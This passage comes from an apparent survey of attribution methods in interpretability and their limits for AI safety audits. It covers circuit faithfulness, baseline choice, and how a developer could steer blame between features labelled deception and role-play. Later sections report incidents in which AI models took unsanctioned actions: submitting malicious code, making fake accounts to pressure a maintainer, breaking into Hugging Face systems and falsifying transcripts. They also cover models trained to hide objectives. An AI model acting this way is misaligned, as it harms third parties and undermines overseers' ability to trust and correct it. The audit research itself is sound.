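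Hanna and colleagues' own tests on six tasks in GPT-2 small support this. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on subject-verb agreement EAP found nothing useful until it had 1,000 connections. But EAP-IG did not consistently estimate removal effects more accurately. Its full ranking of connections agreed less well with activation patching than EAP's did, though it was better at placing the few most important connections near the top. Averaging the slopes on the two prompts, with no blends in between, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. That average is exact in a single layer when the metric contains only products of two components, so the result may be less surprising than it looks, but it suggests that the precise path matters little for ranking.

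Methods with little connection to the axioms also perform well. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues ran, averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR on some tasks. Another entry improved CMD in some cases by discarding connections whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples of the data. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no contrasting prompt. Its method looks for directions that the slopes of the model's weights share across paraphrases, and ranks heads and MLP weights by how strongly they contribute to those directions. The scores have no sign and don't divide any metric among the components, but on 12 tasks in two small models they matched or beat the EAP family.

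Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, instead use component scores that sum to a total by construction. They use exact Shapley values to divide each attention head's score among its query, key and value inputs, which determine where the head attends and what it copies. They report results comparable to those of gradient methods, but not better.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single axiom, because the methods differ in several ways. A cleaner test would replace the fixed activation difference in EAP-IG-inputs with the step-by-step activation changes used in conductance and leave everything else the same. Neither MIB nor the shared task includes that version.

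### Can the tests recognize a good circuit?

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still give little information about a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG and RelP to extract circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. RelP replaces the slope with a relevance signal that conserves credit between layers. Each example's circuit was the top 10 percent of components, and a task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

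| | Whole heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median part of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

The circuits of whole heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

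These two results are compatible because an MLP's EAP-IG score is the sum of its neurons' scores. The MLP can rank near the top on every prompt even if different neurons contribute each time. Ranking whole MLPs against single heads also favors the MLPs, which made up more than 90 percent of the EAP-IG circuits in two of the models.

The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. RelP's conservation of credit may explain part of the difference, but the study can't show which method is closer to the truth.

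Concentrated scores don't guarantee a small circuit either. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small, one of which he had trained to resist small disturbances to its embeddings. On the names task, the resistant model had 26 percent fewer active features at the relevant positions. But the number of connections that EAP-IG needed depended on the standard of faithfulness:

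| Faithfulness | Standard model | Resistant model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Faithfulness itself may rank the worse circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. It measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, then tested how often the circuit gave the model's answer on 100 other prompts. (On the year task described below, any correct answer counted.) Among circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and two other methods on four tasks, the circuit that scored higher on faithfulness did worse on the answer test in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs.

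The choice of baseline had a large effect. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a search method, by swapping components in and out of published ones. On a task that requires a year later than a given one, the wrong circuit scored better on faithfulness in 4.4 percent of pairs when the excluded connections took their values from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when those values were set to zero. With zeros, the wrong circuits that scored better gave a correct year 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the alternatives.

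Geng and colleagues' explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it handles unusual inputs. They selected 100 persistent errors, and restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of them. That is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute, but because they selected the errors, 96 percent isn't an estimate for errors in general. The rates of wrong choices also depend on treating a circuit's top answers as the better standard. Matching probabilities is a different goal from getting the top answers right, and they also replaced the excluded connections when checking the answers, so their standard may be distorted in the same way.

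## Which axioms does a safety audit need?

Auditors examine a model's internals to answer particular questions, such as whether removing a feature would stop the model from giving false answers. The axioms they need depend on the question, and some of the most important questions can't be answered with any axiom.

### The questions and their axioms

In this table, "theorem" means the reason rests on a proof, "experiment" means it rests on measurements, and "judgment" means a reasonable auditor might reject it.

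| The auditor's question | What it needs | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much of the behavior do the named components leave unexplained? | Completeness, with the error term listed as a component | Theorem: whatever the named components don't get, the rest must get |
| Is an idle component getting blame? | Dummy, in its local version | Theorem: a component that makes no difference between baseline and actual state gets zero |
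| Does an average over prompts mean anything? | Additivity (unnecessary for one metric on one prompt) | Theorem: the average share is the share of the average metric |
| Would other units change the verdict? | Scale invariance | Judgment: the units of many activations are arbitrary |
| Would a finer or coarser list of components change it? | Immunity to splitting and merging | Theorem: with completeness, additivity and dummy, this leads to the Aumann-Shapley method |
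| Did a component's role grow between two model versions? | Demand monotonicity, a fixed baseline and matching components | Theorem: without monotonicity, a share can fall as the activation grows. Judgment: which components match |
| Would removing the component stop the behavior? | No axiom: remove it and measure | Theorem: circuits with equal shares can respond differently |
| Would turning it down slightly weaken the behavior? | No axiom: turn it down and measure | Theorem and experiment: shares can be as uninformative as a guess |
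| Does the component represent what its label says? | No axiom: test the label on new prompts | Judgment: the axioms concern numbers, not meanings |

Completeness lets an auditor measure how much of a model's behavior an attribution leaves unexplained, but the unexplained percentage depends on the baseline. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how much of a model's prediction loss it recovers. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and to 12 when zeros replace them. The autoencoder recovers 95 percent of the difference between 2.0 and 12. If the baseline uses mean activations instead of zeros, and these raise the loss only to 4.5, the same autoencoder recovers 80 percent.

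Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model predict text as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The user leogao replied that a baseline of zeros "gives misleadingly big numbers".

No additive method meets every requirement in the table. Requiring immunity to splitting leads to the Aumann-Shapley method, which violates demand monotonicity. An auditor can therefore safely compare its shares across different lists of components, but not across model versions. Removal effects are safer for comparing versions because, if the metric never falls as a component's activation rises, the component's removal effect can't fall when its activation grows and nothing else changes. In the earlier example of ab/(a + b), amplifying a lowers its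 Aumann-Shapley share but raises its removal effect.

Comparing versions also requires using the same baseline for both. Suppose the metric equals one component's activation, which is 1 on the test prompt in the old version and 3 in the new one. If the baseline is each version's own mean activation, 0 in the old and 2.5 in the new, the component's share falls from 1 to 0.5. If the baseline is 0 for both, its share rises from 1 to 3. Using each version's own mean can hide the change an auditor should worry about most, which is a component becoming more active on every prompt.

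The components must also match across models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses one set of sparse features as audit variables across a panel of reference models, so every model has the same coordinates. This helps match the components but does not determine which baseline to use.

Recent evidence supports directly measuring the effect of removing a feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler scores to probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's sparse autoencoder features. The scores recovered the causal effects of inserting a feature better than chance, but not those of removing one. Since the scores explain the probe's output, part of the failure may come from differences between the probe and the model.

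### A worked audit

Suppose a model gives a user a false answer. The auditor's metric is the logit of the false answer minus the logit of the true one, and it rises by 2 from the baseline to the actual prompt. Two features, a and b, produce this rise through the function in the running example, a²b, with a = 1 and b = 2 on the prompt and both at zero in the baseline. The developer has labeled feature a "deception" and feature b "role-play", and would prefer to blame role-play.

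As before, deception gets two thirds of the rise under the Aumann-Shapley method, one third under the serial method and half under the Shapley-Shubik method. The axioms that all three satisfy therefore don't help identify the main cause.

Four runs of the network give firmer results:

| Deception | Role-play | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Baseline | 0 |
| Actual | Baseline | 0 |
| Baseline | Actual | 0 |
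| Actual | Actual | 2 |

One-way paths and their averages can divide the rise in any proportion, from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The auditor may therefore report that:

- the metric rises by 2 from the baseline;
- setting either feature to its baseline cancels the whole rise, and neither feature produces any of it alone;
- deception's share lies anywhere from 0 to 2, depending on the path, with role-play getting the rest, so the shares don't rank the features;
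- halving deception lowers the metric from 2 to 0.5, while halving role-play lowers it to 1.

The halving test takes two more runs and reveals a real difference between the features, which matters to an engineer who wants to weaken the behavior without removing a feature entirely. But the claim that "deception accounts for two thirds of the false answer" depends on the choice of the straight line as well as on the model.

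The range over paths is sometimes narrow enough to determine the ranking. If the metric were a²b + 5a, the total would be 7. Deception's share would be between 5 and 7 and role-play's between 0 and 2, so every one-way path would rank deception first.

In a real network, a component's interactions can have different signs, so the effects of switching it on alone and of removing it may not be its smallest and largest possible shares. Each effect is still its share under some one-way path, so the full range of shares is at least as wide as the gap between the two effects. A wide gap is enough to reject a ranking, but shares can still differ across paths when the gap is narrow.

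### What an interested party can influence

Even a ranking that holds on every path can depend on the baseline. In the worked audit, the metric is zero at each of these baselines, so the total is always 2:

| Baseline for deception and role-play | Range for deception | Range for role-play | Removal effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
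| 0.8 and 0 | 0 to 0.72 | 1.28 to 2 | 0.72 and 2 |

Every path attributes the behavior to deception when the baseline is 0 for deception and 1.5 for role-play, and to role-play when the baseline is 0.8 for deception and 0 for role-play. A developer could get either result by choosing a contrasting prompt on which one of the features is already active. The removal test doesn't prevent this, because it sets components to the same baseline.

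A party that chooses the path can move the blame anywhere within the range. If it also chooses the units, even an ordinary path like the serial method's can produce nearly any split.

Choosing the metric is a less obvious way to change a feature's share. Suppose another feature adds 1 to the logits of both the false answer and a refusal. Its share is 1 if the metric compares the false answer with the true one, but 0 if it compares the false answer with a refusal. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only a list of important features won't know which comparison the auditor used.

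Whoever trains the autoencoder also decides which features exist. A larger autoencoder can split "deception" into finer features that all fall below a reporting cutoff, as in the earlier example. A smaller one might have no deception feature, and the credit would go to other features or the error term. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

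### Attribution in published audits

OpenAI researchers have published an unusually clear account of attribution in an investigation of misbehavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that became broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one aligned, with the same prompt for both members of a pair. For each feature, they computed

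score = −(g · d)((h − h̄) · d)

where h is the layer's activation, h̄ is its mean over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the slope of the completion's loss in h. A positive score means that the feature made the completion more likely. They averaged the scores over the prompt's words and word fragments, subtracted the aligned completion's score from the misaligned one's, and averaged over the pairs.

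This is attribution patching with a mean baseline. Additivity justifies subtracting the two scores because both completions follow the same prompt and so have the same activations on it. The result is exactly the score for the difference between the completions' log-probabilities.

The scores don't satisfy completeness, even when the loss is linear in the activations. The formula measures how far the whole activation moved in a feature's direction, and the directions overlap. Suppose the activation moves by 1 in one feature's direction, and the loss falls at a rate of 1 in that direction. That feature scores 1, but another feature at 45 degrees to it scores ½, even if that second feature is inactive in the autoencoder. Two features with the same direction would each get the full score. The formula is therefore unsuitable for measuring how much of the behavior is unexplained, or for showing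 that an inactive feature did not contribute.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it only to choose 100 candidates, typically from about 2 million features. They then tested the candidates by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, and had GPT-5 grade the results. Steering changed the amount of misalignment for more of these candidates than for the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The same was true in a second case, which used 148 pairs and a model that inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs. One feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first in both cases. Adding it to an aligned model increased misalignment by 53 percent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 percent.

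These experiments are good evidence that attribution helps find features worth testing. Adding a feature to an aligned model shows that the feature can produce the behavior, while subtracting it from the misaligned model is closer to a removal test. But these follow-up tests can't recover features that attribution missed. If two features fully back each other up, both have a slope of zero, so attribution would select neither for testing.

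The method also requires examples of the bad behavior. OpenAI's earlier *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) acknowledges a similar advantage over realistic audits, where auditors may not have an evaluation that reveals the problem. The most relevant features in that study also ranked high when the researchers compared activations on the fine-tuning data alone. An auditor could use such a comparison to look for behaviors to test, but no attribution axiom can supply a metric for a behavior nobody has thought of.

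Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used an intervention to test a proposed mechanism in *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1 percent of them when the user first stated a harmful purpose. They traced the errors to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced attention to the correct answer. Steering against a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent, recovering about 87 percent of the loss. This is strong evidence of that feature's role and doesn't depend on any rule for dividing credit. An attribution graph with frozen attention could have missed this mechanism because it changes where the heads attend.

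System cards, which developers publish with new models, also combine attribution with other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with attribution graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic also repeated some behavioral tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated, which directly tests the effect of removing them. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's later card for Mythos Preview, reports that steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions by about 4 percent, while steering toward negative emotions or rigor reduced them by 5 to 6 percent.

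In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions for users and that internal analyses indicated it was aware these were transgressive. Completeness and additivity can't support a claim about awareness, because it depends on whether researchers have interpreted the activations correctly.

Incident investigations raise the same issue. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic and AISI separately investigated why the model acted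 this way and published their findings on the same day.

Outside evaluators need access to a model to attribute its behavior to components. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't query the main model involved. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Evidence from activations would have been valuable, though the agents' long, complex tasks are also hard for current interpretability methods.

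Even with access to a model's internals, examining them isn't always the most effective approach. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses tests on models trained to have hidden objectives and deny them. In these tests, automated attacks that wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue often did better than automated investigations of its internals.

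In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, toward monitoring and investigating misbehavior. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. It would be odd to rely more heavily on component shares than on these tools, since the shares don't even predict what removing a component would do.

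### Proposals for disclosure

Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist is built around five choices: what a feature's absence means, the reference state, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit through the network. Their survey is mainly about inputs, so an auditor studying internal components should also report the layer, the list of components, the size of the error term, and which components fell below the cutoff.

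Lin and Liu address claims about causes. They want researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the claimed cause. Their proposal has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a separate section, with reasons and evidence for each.
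4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would follow if the main assumptions failed.

In the worked audit, the claim that deception caused the false answer would require at least three assumptions: removing the feature doesn't activate a backup, the logit difference is a good measure of the behavior, and the feature represents deception. Lin and Liu's slogan, "Validation is not identification," applies here because a large removal effect doesn't establish the last two assumptions.

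Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part. They also report finding none in a larger sample of 30, but the coders of that sample saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they couldn't have known what sections the papers contained. Lin and Liu's estimate that 19 to 26 of the 30 treated a validation score as causal support has the same weakness. The case for disclosing assumptions doesn't depend on these figures, since a reader can't evaluate a causal claim without knowing what it assumes.

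Disclosure alone doesn't stop a developer from trying 20 baselines and reporting the most flattering one. Lin and Liu's fourth requirement helps because it calls for evidence about what happens under other assumptions. Auditors could go further by fixing the metric, baseline and list of components before seeing any shares, or by letting an outside evaluator choose them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A precise-looking percentage from a selected baseline could easily create such confidence.

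An auditor should also say whether the removal tests covered components singly or in groups. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a three-component circuit in which one component carries the correct answer and the other two cancel each other out. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing the canceling pair together leaves its answer correct. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss some that the circuit doesn't need.

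Hadad and colleagues also offer a stronger alternative to disclosing a baseline. They use software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every replacement activation that a given range of inputs can produce. Choosing a different baseline within that range then can't overturn the result. In their experiments, tiny perturbations broke circuits that standard sampling had found. However, they tested the method on vision models, and such proofs are much harder to obtain for large language models.
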